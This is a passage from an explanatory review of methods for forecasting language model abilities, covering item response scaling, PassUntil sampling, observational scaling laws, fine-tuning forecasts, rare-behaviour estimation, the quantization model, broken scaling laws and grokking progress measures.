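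In 2024 OpenAI had already released o1, a model that does better by computing for longer before it answers. Neither the simple tools nor the fitted curves accounted for this, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might therefore be too conservative.

### Borrowing from school exams

Most of these methods treat a benchmark as one number. Examiners have long done something more refined. In item response theory, which standardised tests like the American SAT use, each question has its own difficulty and each test-taker has an ability, and the two together give the chance of a right answer:

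*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*(*θ* − *z*)))

Here *θ* is the ability, *z* the difficulty, and *d* how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply this to language models. Koyejo and Schaeffer, of the 2023 Stanford paper, are among the authors. They find that a model's ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so that

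*θ* = *a* · log(compute) + *b*

A forecaster can extend this line to a larger model and then put the new *θ* into the formula for each question. With *d* = 1, the results look like this:

| Ability *θ* | Easy question (*z* = 0) | Hard question (*z* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |

As ability rises, scores on the easy question improve clearly while scores on the hard one are still near the floor, so easy questions can be used to forecast a hard one if its difficulty is known. The group tested this by estimating abilities from ARC-Easy alone and predicting the curve for ARC-Challenge, and the predictions followed the real scores closely. This partly addresses Epoch's problem with tasks on which models have barely begun to improve.

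The main experiment used 6,612 versions of small models, trained on 25 different mixtures of data, and 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers used five of the mixtures to estimate the questions' difficulties. For models trained on the other 20, they asked only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. They also recorded the probability that a model gave to the right answer, not just whether it was right. In a simulation of the simplest version of the theory, using these probabilities reduced the number of test-takers needed to estimate the difficulties accurately from at least 64 to two.

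The method matched the best conventional one on three benchmarks, MMLU and the two ARC sets, and beat it on four. It found no usable trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues say this is because nearly all the questions in those three are about equally hard, so the answers reveal little about ability. They also say the method needs 99.9 percent fewer questions. If 50 questions per benchmark means 500 in all, the reduction is closer to 98.7 percent.

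These results measure how often the method correctly predicted which of two data mixtures would give the better model, across every pair of mixtures. That is what a developer needs when choosing training data, but it is narrower than forecast error, because a method can rank models correctly and still be wrong about how good all of them will be. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) presents the work as a way to predict how the largest language models will scale, but the largest model in this experiment had 1 billion parameters, fewer than the third-largest GPT-3 model that outsiders could query in 2023.

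The method also requires the difficulty of each question beforehand, which is measured using models that have already answered it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to established benchmarks, and that difficulties measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. In a smaller experiment, they studied how success improves when a model makes many attempts at a question. They removed questions with extremely low success rates, where a new ability would first become visible, because these did not help to tell the models apart.

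## October 2023: measuring very small success rates to forecast when an ability appears

Neither Epoch's method nor OpenAI's could handle tasks on which small models scored zero. In October 2023 Hu and colleagues, a group based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that many of these zeros are really very small success rates, which researchers can measure by sampling enough answers. They used their method, PassUntil, to forecast the scores of models they trained themselves.

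### Sampling until an answer passes

A language model usually chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Most tests allow only one attempt per question, so a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem will almost certainly score zero on it.

Hu and colleagues first checked whether small models have a small but nonzero chance of success. They gave four public models questions from two BIG-bench tasks: Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a row of emojis, and Date Understanding. With up to 10,000 attempts per question, the models got most of them right at least once.

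PassUntil turns this into a measurement. For each question, a program samples an answer, checks it immediately, and keeps sampling until *r* answers have passed. If that takes *K* samples, then

success rate ≈ *r*/*K*

If *r* is 2 and the second correct answer is the 5,000th sample, the estimate is 0.04 percent. Easy questions need only a few samples, which leaves more computing time for hard ones. With enough samples, the method can in principle detect any success rate above zero, but the researchers stopped at 10,000 samples on coding problems and 100,000 on the other tasks. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once within the 100,000-sample limit.

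They also kept *r* at 1 or 2 to save computing, so the estimate for any single question is rough and tends to be too high. When *r* is 2 and the true rate is low, *r*/*K* averages about twice the true rate. The forecasts use the logarithm of the rate, which reduces the effect of this error.

Lucky guesses become a serious problem at such low success rates. The researchers removed nine of the 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words. One was *It*, which turns up in almost any answer. They had no remedy for multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time, and it would take nearly 20 million answers to bring the standard error of that score down to 0.01 percentage points. PassUntil therefore works only on open questions, and only if a program can check the answers. Such checks are easy for code and film titles, but not for a plan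 that takes weeks to carry out.

### The task scaling law

Measuring a tiny success rate helps a forecaster only if it grows in a regular way. Hu and colleagues derive a formula for its growth from the scaling law for loss, much as the Stanford group did for exact-match accuracy. They assume that one right answer is much more likely than any other, that a strong enough model would get it right every time, and that the loss on each of its tokens falls with model size *N* at the same rate *a*. The loss on token *i* is then *c*ᵢ · *N*^(−*a*). Since a token's probability is exp(−loss), multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives

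success = exp(−*c* · *N*^(−*a*))

where *c* is the sum of the *c*ᵢ. This is the task scaling law. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign leaves *c* · *N*^(−*a*), and taking the logarithm again gives

ln(−ln(success)) = ln *c* − *a* · ln *N*

This is a straight line in ln *N* with slope −*a*, so two small models are enough to determine it. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding ability has the same form but uses compute instead of model size.

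As an invented example, suppose PassUntil measures a success rate of 0.001 percent for a model with 0.1 billion parameters and 0.1 percent for one with 0.4 billion. The value in the second column of the table falls from 11.51 to 6.91, which is 0.6 times the original. Under the law, it is multiplied by 0.6 each time the model's size quadruples.

| Parameters | −ln(success) | Success rate | Expected right answers out of 100 |
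|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion (measured) | 11.51 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 0.4 billion (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1.6 billion (forecast) | 4.14 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 6.4 billion (forecast) | 2.49 | 8% | 8 |
| 25.6 billion (forecast) | 1.49 | 22% | 22 |

On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next smallest would have a 90 percent chance of scoring zero. On a normal graph, the ability would seem to appear suddenly somewhere above a billion parameters.

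Measurement errors also have a fairly small effect on the forecast. The forecast for the largest model is 22 percent. It would be 29 percent if the smallest model's true success rate were half the measured one, and 17 percent if it were double. Epoch's S-curves were far more sensitive to errors in scores near the floor.

A longer answer also leaves the line straight. Doubling the number of tokens roughly doubles *c*, which raises the line without changing its slope. Long answers do produce steep rises in accuracy, as the Stanford group had shown, but the task scaling law already accounts for this. In practice, small models may produce correct long answers too rarely for anyone to measure their success rates.

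### Forecasts for a model with 2.4 billion parameters

To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained seven models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters on computer code, and a second series of the same sizes on a mixture of code and ordinary text. They fitted the law to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict how often the largest one would succeed.

They made each forecast in two ways. The simpler way was to draw one line through the average success rate on the whole test. The other was to draw a line for each question, because questions can differ enormously. On one HumanEval problem, the smallest model succeeded 0.4 percent of the time and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 80 percent. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded only 0.8 percent of the time. An average of the two would mostly reflect the easy problem,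 and would rise more slowly once models had mastered that problem.

| Test | Training text | Actual | Forecast from one line | Forecast from a line per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best-known result, the first HumanEval forecast, was off by 0.05 percent of the actual value. Some of that accuracy must be luck, because the method measures single questions only roughly. The same procedure was off by 1.7 percent on Date Understanding, 2.9 percent on the other HumanEval forecast and 19 percent on Emoji Movie. Forecasts from the single line were off by 9 to 21 percent, which is still good for such small numbers.

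For questions that the small models rarely or never solved, the researchers used the loss on the correct answer. They learned from easier questions how loss relates to success rate, extrapolated the loss on each hard question to the largest model, and converted that loss into a predicted success rate. This goes further than OpenAI's forecast, but it relies on loss as a substitute for success.

The forecasts did not reach far ahead. The largest model used about 2.5 times the compute of the next largest, which amounts to eight months of progress if the biggest training runs grow fourfold a year. It still failed more than 99 percent of the time on Emoji Movie and Date Understanding. The experiment therefore shows that very small success rates grow predictably over a short range, but it does not track any ability from near zero to competence. Hu and colleagues had not tried the method on models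 with 10 billion parameters or more.

### Tasks that improve faster than the law allows

The researchers also measured eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the points curved downwards from the straight line the law predicts, so each increase in size helped more than expected. On the other three, some of the smallest models gave no right answer in 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curve.

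Hu and colleagues call this pattern accelerated emergence, and it could ruin a forecast. In the invented example, −ln(success) is multiplied by 0.6 with every fourfold increase in size. Suppose the factor were 0.6 only between the two measured models and then fell to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The measured success rates would be the same, but the next three models would succeed 3, 25 and 66 percent of the time instead of the predicted 1.6, 8 and 22 percent.

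Hu and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that these tasks need several reasoning steps that must all succeed. They prove that this would bend the line the other way. If every step follows the task scaling law but some improve faster than others, the faster steps raise the success rate early on, and then the slowest step holds it back. Multi-step reasoning may still explain a steep rise on an ordinary graph, but it can't explain acceleration beyond the law.

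Hu and colleagues favour the explanation that a model contains several internal mechanisms, or circuits, that can each solve the task. If each circuit follows its own straight line and the model's success depends on the best one, the overall curve follows whichever line is lowest at each size, so it can only bend downwards. A formula with two circuits fitted the data better than the plain law, but it had four adjustable constants instead of two, and the data covered at most seven models and only 20 questions per task. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial, and they did not look for the circuits inside the models.

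If they are right, better measurement alone cannot solve the problem. While a model is small, nearly all its successes may come from a circuit that improves slowly, and a faster-improving one may contribute too few to detect with any practical number of samples. The researchers warn that a curve fitted to this early stage could miss a stronger circuit that takes over later. They fitted curves to these tasks only after seeing the results, and do not claim that they could have predicted them.

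### Learning from a hundred public models

Training a series of models to forecast one task is expensive and gives only a few points on a curve. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 models that other developers had already released. These models do not fit on a single curve of performance against compute, because some developers train much more capable models than others with the same compute.

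The researchers collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 of these models, from 21 families. The scores rise together so closely that one weighted average accounts for nearly 80 percent of the differences between models, and three account for about 97 percent. Within a family, the main average rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope varies widely between families, and was four times as large for Meta's Llama 2 models as for its older OPT models.

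An observational scaling law predicts the score on a harder task from these three averages, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃ + *b*)))

Here the *w*s and *b* are fitted constants. The researchers fitted most of their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. Four of the tasks came from Wei's list of emergent abilities. The table compares typical errors, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, calculated from the published squared errors.

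| Task | Predicting from compute | Predicting from benchmark averages |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

With this many models on the graph, the supposed jumps looked like ordinary S-curves. Ruan and colleagues could often predict where performance on a task would rise sharply, using models that scored only slightly better than chance. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. The formulas still worked well, even though one of those models, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 450 times the compute of the largest model in the standard fit.

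The formula requires the new model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so someone must either train the model first or predict those scores another way, as Pimpale and colleagues later did from release dates. On its own, an observational scaling law can be used to estimate how a finished model will do on a test that is expensive to run, but not to forecast the model's abilities before it is trained. The estimate also depends on developers not having trained on the benchmarks, because doing so would raise the average scores without improving anything else.

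Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the results of weaker models. The typical error was about 1.5 points on one collection of agent tasks and 6 on another. Those errors are small, but the predictions were tested on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for the first collection, and on only GPT-4 for the second.

### Bringing the transition forward by fine-tuning

None of these methods works for a multiple-choice test on which every existing model is still guessing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gets a signal even there by fine-tuning models, which means training finished models a little further, in this case on examples of the task. The researchers found that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, when they are weaker, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more examples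 they used for fine-tuning, the earlier the improvement began.

Their method has three stages. They fine-tune many weak versions of a model on different amounts of data and find the loss at which scores start to rise for each amount. They then fit a formula to these turning points:

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (ln *D*)^*α* + *C*

*E* is the loss at the turning point, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted constants. Finally, the researchers extend the formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. In an invented example, scores start to rise at a loss of 2.3 with 4,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 250. The turning point falls by 0.1 each time the data shrinks to a quarter, so with five examples in a prompt it should come at about 1.8. A developer can then use the scaling law for loss to work out how large a model must be to reach that loss.

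Snell and colleagues back-tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public series of models. They fitted the formula to partly trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which were at chance, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion models. These are the greatest leads at which the forecast succeeded, with the time each would represent if compute in the largest runs grew fourfold a year:

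| Benchmark | Lead in compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3× | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 6 months |

A year would be a useful warning, but these leads are best cases. On GSM8K, one forecast with a shorter lead narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it comes within 0.1 of the true loss. Under a simple power law with an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.8 times the compute. A forecast that counts as successful could therefore be wrong by more than the whole lead on CoLA, though many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1.

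They also made one forecast they could not check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent. They predicted that a model trained in the same way would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta's next large model, with 405 billion parameters, used different data and far more of it, so its results would not show whether the forecast was right.

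To use this method, a forecaster needs access to partly trained versions of a model, their loss, and hundreds or thousands of examples of the task. For a dangerous ability, someone would have to collect those examples and deliberately train a model on them. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a real change inside the model or only brings out abilities already there.

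### Scoring a model against a correct solution

A weak model can also be measured with less compute by showing it a correct solution and recording the probability it assigns to each token. Hu and colleagues had pointed out that this does not reveal the success rate, because most problems have several right answers. The probabilities can still be a useful predictor.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tested this on the Pythia models with 128 problems from GSM8K. It fitted the relationship between the success rate and the probability that a model gives the reference solutions. This fit stayed nearly the same even when it used only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, while fits based on compute had needed much larger models to become stable. However, the greater stability did not make the forecasts clearly more accurate. A forecaster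 would also have to predict the probability that the future model will give those solutions, which adds more error.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) supplement the probability with other measures, such as how often the expert's next token is the model's first choice. They give extra weight to rare words or to points where the model's predictions are uncertain. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial step when given the solution up to that point. By tracking such measures during training, the researchers forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of other methods.

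The 18-fold increase is larger than any of Snell's leads, but the forecast extends a training run that has already begun. The forecast also requires written solutions. When Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning tests in another experiment, they took the solutions from three stronger AI models. For an ability that no AI system has yet, human experts would have to write the solutions, and for some dangerous tasks no complete solution may exist.

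### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

A low success rate can be dangerous even if no better model ever appears. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.1 percent, that is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats success over many attempts as a separate forecasting problem and estimates it from a total of 10,000 samples.

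A developer may test a model on 1,000 questions and see no harmful answer, then release it to users who ask billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict what such a test would miss. They measured the probability that the model's answer to each question shows the unwanted behaviour, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions *n* increases.

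They found that ln(−ln(highest probability)) falls in roughly a straight line with ln *n*. The task scaling law uses the same double logarithm, but here it comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the riskiest question in 100 has a probability of 0.0001 percent and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.01 percent. Extending the line gives 0.2 percent for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7 percent for the riskiest in 100,000.

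In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolates from typical questions. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions.

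This method forecasts how a model will behave over up to about 1,000 times as many uses as were tested, but not how the next model will behave. It also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their questions to the model.

Later methods need fewer samples to measure rare behaviours. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers sample answers from a deliberately unsafe model and correct for how likely the real model is to give each one. They can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling with that many would usually find no cases. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such measurements from forecasts of when failures will appear as use grows. Very low estimates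 are also hard to check. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports close agreement with ordinary sampling where researchers could run both, and claims accuracy only for that range of probabilities.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a case where even a perfect fit to the test results would mislead. Suppose that one use in 100,000 triggers a kind of failure unrelated to the others. A test of 1,000 uses has a 99 percent chance of containing no such case, while a million uses after release will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the forecast extrapolates only from the ordinary failures, and the data show no sign of the failure that will matter most, as with a circuit that has yet to take over.

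## Why smooth averages can hide jumps inside a model

Hu and colleagues suspected that some tasks improve faster than their law predicts because a better circuit takes over inside the model as it grows. Other researchers had been working on a more general version of this idea, in which a model's average loss can fall smoothly even though it learns each piece of knowledge abruptly, if those pieces are separate. Anyone tracking only the average would then miss hidden jumps, which are large gains in ability that the measurements in use don't show in advance.

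### A power law made of small steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn this idea into a theory that also explains scaling laws. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, or "quanta", each of which the network either has or lacks. A piece might be a fact or a method for adding numbers. They also assume that networks learn the most frequently useful pieces first, and that the share of predictions for which the *k*th piece matters follows a power law, proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)).

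A toy example shows how this produces a smooth curve. Suppose each prediction depends on exactly one piece, and the loss is 0 if the model has learned that piece and 1 if it hasn't. Let the *k*th piece matter for a share 1/(*k*(*k*+1)) of predictions, which is a half for the first piece, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. All the shares add to 1, and the shares of the pieces after the *n*th add to 1/(*n*+1). A model that has learned the first *n* pieces therefore has an average loss of 1/(*n*+1).

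| Pieces learned | Average loss | Loss on predictions that depend on piece 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0 |

The average loss falls in an almost straight line on a logarithmic graph. When the model learns piece 100, it goes from failing every prediction that depends on that piece to getting them all right, but its average loss falls by only 0.0001.

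In general, the shares of the pieces after the *n*th add up to roughly a constant times *n*^(−*α*). If each piece takes the same number of parameters, a model with *N* parameters can hold a number of pieces proportional to *N*, so its loss above the irreducible part falls as *N*^(−*α*). Kaplan and colleagues had found a scaling law of this form in practice.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial data set of 500 puzzles, some far more common than others. Each input named a puzzle and supplied 100 bits. The correct answer depended on whether three of those bits, a different set for each puzzle, contained an odd or even number of ones. Average loss fell with network size as a power law. But on each puzzle, networks failed below roughly a certain size and succeeded above it. The experiment shows that many small jumps can add up to a scaling law, but the researchers designed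 the puzzles to satisfy their own assumptions.

The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these other tokens depends on many pieces at once, which could be true but makes the theory hard to refute. They concede that it might be simpler to assume the underlying process is smooth. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

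"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" then tried to identify the individual skills that, in its theory, a model learns. It grouped 10,000 tokens by which of a small model's parameters most affected each prediction. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the group sizes, ranked from largest to smallest, should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would also fit a wide range of other values.

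Later theorists have kept the idea of discrete skills but changed the details. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls over training steps. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives power laws from the barriers a network must overcome during training, without assuming that the usefulness of skills follows a power law. Different mechanisms can produce the same smooth curve, so a good fit does not show which one produced it.

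Michaud and colleagues conclude that forecasters could predict an ability from how often it would help a model predict its training text. In the toy example, piece 100 matters once in 10,100 predictions, so if a network needs a thousand examples to learn it, the training text must contain about 10 million predictions. This method would not require any existing model to have the ability. But nobody knows how to count the places in a training set where, say, skill at planning a cyberattack would help predict the next word. The method also treats the pieces as independent, though Michaud and colleagues think it may be more realistic to assume that some depend on others.

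### How a small fall in loss multiplies combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from a puzzle about the size of these effects. Large increases in scale barely change the loss, yet they seem to change what models can do a great deal. The explanation is that most of the loss is irreducible. They use a scaling law that other researchers had fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

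*L* = 1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens this gives 2.11. Multiplying both by ten brings the loss down to 1.86, only 12 percent lower. But the part above the irreducible 1.61, which Arora and Goyal identify with the model's mistakes, falls by half, from 0.50 to 0.25.

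They then assume that each passage of text requires a random handful of skills. In the sentence "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of politics to work out who "they" are. Suppose that a model makes a serious mistake on 10 percent of passages, and a model with ten times the parameters and data does so on 5 percent. If the passages are joined in pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10 percent of the pairs, the same rate as the smaller model on single passages. Each pair contains twice as many skills as a single passage, so the mathematics guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs of skills that it guarantees the smaller model on single skills. Another tenfold increase in parameters and data extends the guarantee to sets of four.

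Ten thousand basic skills can form about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion sets of four, and the latter is far more than any training text could cover. A model that is competent on even a tenth of the sets of four must handle many combinations it has never seen. So the view that a model only repeats what is in its training data offers little reassurance to someone worried about new abilities.

However, the theory does not predict sudden jumps, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Under the theory, ten times the parameters and ten times the data at least double the number of skills a model can combine. That scaling takes about a hundred times the compute, so if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, each guaranteed doubling would take more than three years, though actual progress could be faster. The greater danger is that testers check skills one at a time and never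 try most combinations.

The guarantee also covers an average over random combinations of skills, so it can't be used to predict when a model will manage a particular dangerous combination. Loss might fall mainly on everyday text and hardly at all on chemistry, and Arora and Goyal say their theory cannot predict the rate of improvement within a subject. The theory also rests on the untested assumption that the loss above the irreducible part closely tracks a model's mistakes on questions about what it has read.

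### Curves that bend

So far the average curve has been a straight line on a logarithmic graph, with the jumps hidden underneath. Sometimes the curve being measured bends too. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend it is

*y* = *a* + *b* · *x*^(−*c*₀) · (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*)

Here *y* is the error, *x* is the amount of data, parameters or compute, and *a* is the irreducible part of the error. The slope before the bend is *c*₀, and *c*₁ is how much steeper the curve becomes after it. The bend is at *d*, and a smaller *f* makes it sharper.

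The bend's sharpness determines whether anyone can see it coming. This table shows how far the reducible error falls below the original power law when *c*₁ is 2, for two hypothetical bends, one sharp and one gentle.

| Scale, relative to the bend | Sharp bend (*f* = 0.1) | Gentle bend (*f* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 56% |
| 1 | 13% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 89% |

A forecaster halfway to the sharp bend would have to measure the error to within 0.02 percent to detect any departure from the old trend line. By the time the scale has quadrupled, the error is a quarter of what that line predicts.

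Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than 1,000 training runs for each amount of data. The curve bent at around 415 training examples, but their fits predicted the rest of it accurately only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. When they replaced the real results with noise-free simulated ones, they still needed data from about 415 examples onwards. Better measurement could therefore make an accurate forecast possible once the data reached the bend, but not earlier.

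On an existing collection of language tasks, their formula gave the best extrapolation 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the runner-up. In most of their experiments, though, the fitted data included the region around a bend, so they mostly tested whether the formula could predict the rest of a curve once the bend had begun. The formula also needs a lot of data. With a single bend it has six constants to fit, and GPT-3 came in only eight sizes. The researchers predicted the largest GPT-3's score on some tasks from the other seven sizes, but say that scores on many other tasks vary so much between training runs that seven sizes would be far too few. They worry that needing so much data gives large companies more foresight than universities.

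Curves can also bend toward slower progress. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the loss of language models with a sum of two power laws. The term that falls more slowly eventually dominates, so progress slows compared with the early trend. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most extrapolation methods give a single best estimate, and proposes a Bayesian alternative. A range of possible curves better reflects the uncertainty when a bend may lie ahead, but measurements made well before a sharp bend still cannot show where it is.

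### Progress inside a network before its score moves

Measurements inside a network might reveal a coming jump even if scores can't. The clearest demonstration is *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* by Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), which used the kind of puzzle that Michaud's group later used. They trained networks on random strings of bits to predict whether a few particular bits, such as three out of 50, contained an odd or an even number of ones. The networks had to learn which bits mattered.

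A network that uses only two of the three relevant bits does no better than a coin toss, because the remaining bit changes the answer half the time. Partial knowledge doesn't improve the score under any metric applied to the answers, so the softer scoring that the Stanford group recommended for arithmetic would not help. In most of the experiments, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then quickly fell to zero.

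Barak and colleagues give good evidence that the network was not guessing at random until it got lucky. With random guessing, the first success is more likely to come on the first try than on any later one, but they saw no such early successes in a million training runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's initial parameters and very little on which examples it saw. For a simplified network, they proved that training steadily strengthens the right solution even while the error stays above 49 percent for almost the entire run.

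They called a quantity that tracks such invisible improvement a progress measure. Six months later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues found progress measures by reverse-engineering a trained network, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises examples and only later learns to solve new ones. Steinhardt had listed grokking among his shifts.

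The researchers trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. Its training data was 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on the rest then rose to nearly 100 percent.

The researchers examined the finished network and worked out how it added. It converted each number into angles on a circle, using five frequencies of rotation, then combined the angles by trigonometry and computed the answer from the result. The researchers could then take earlier versions of the network and delete everything from the output except those five frequencies. If the remaining output gave better answers from one version to the next, the network was building its general method. They also deleted only the five frequencies to see how much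 the network still relied on memory.

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Performance on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the examples | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method forms | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises suddenly |

The network had therefore built its general method well before its score improved. The score rose only when weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. The right measure could have shown progress for about 8,000 passes before the jump. This is the best evidence that a sudden gain in ability can follow a long, measurable build-up.

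It is less clear how much this resembles what happens in large language models. The delay between memorising and generalising disappeared when the researchers used enough training data, and grokking did not occur without weight decay or a similar constraint. Language models often see most of their training text only once or a few times, as Arora and Goyal note, so they have less chance to memorise first and generalise later.

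*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies a more realistic case, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. During training, its loss fell sharply as it learned grammar in two stages. First, the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence each other, came to match the grammatical structure of sentences. How closely it matched then levelled off, while the loss kept falling steeply and the model gained grammatical abilities. Both changes were still abrupt when the researchers used continuous metrics.

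Here the internal change appeared shortly before the external one and so gave some warning of it. The researchers could compare the model's attention with sentence diagrams because linguists have long had an agreed way to diagram grammar. For most of the abilities that worry safety researchers, nobody has a comparable description of what to look for inside a model.

### Jumps during training and jumps between models

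These experiments on bits, clock sums and grammar follow networks as they train, whereas Wei and colleagues described differences between finished models of different sizes. A jump during training can occur without a jump between sizes. If every model in a family suddenly learns grammar a tenth of the way through its training, the finished models will all know grammar, and their scores will show no jump from one size to the next. A jump appears between sizes only if the smaller models finish training before they reach it.

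By saving copies of a model during training and testing them every day, a developer could catch a jump in the middle of a run soon after it happened, provided it was testing for the right ability. It could then stop the run or add safeguards before release. A jump between model sizes is harder to anticipate, because the forecast has to come before the larger model exists. A progress measure would help only if it improved steadily from one finished model to the next, and Nanda's group did not test for that.

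### The luck of a training run

Training also involves chance, because a network starts with random parameters and sees its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Researchers who study scaling usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and found that chance alone can make the same ability look smooth or emergent.

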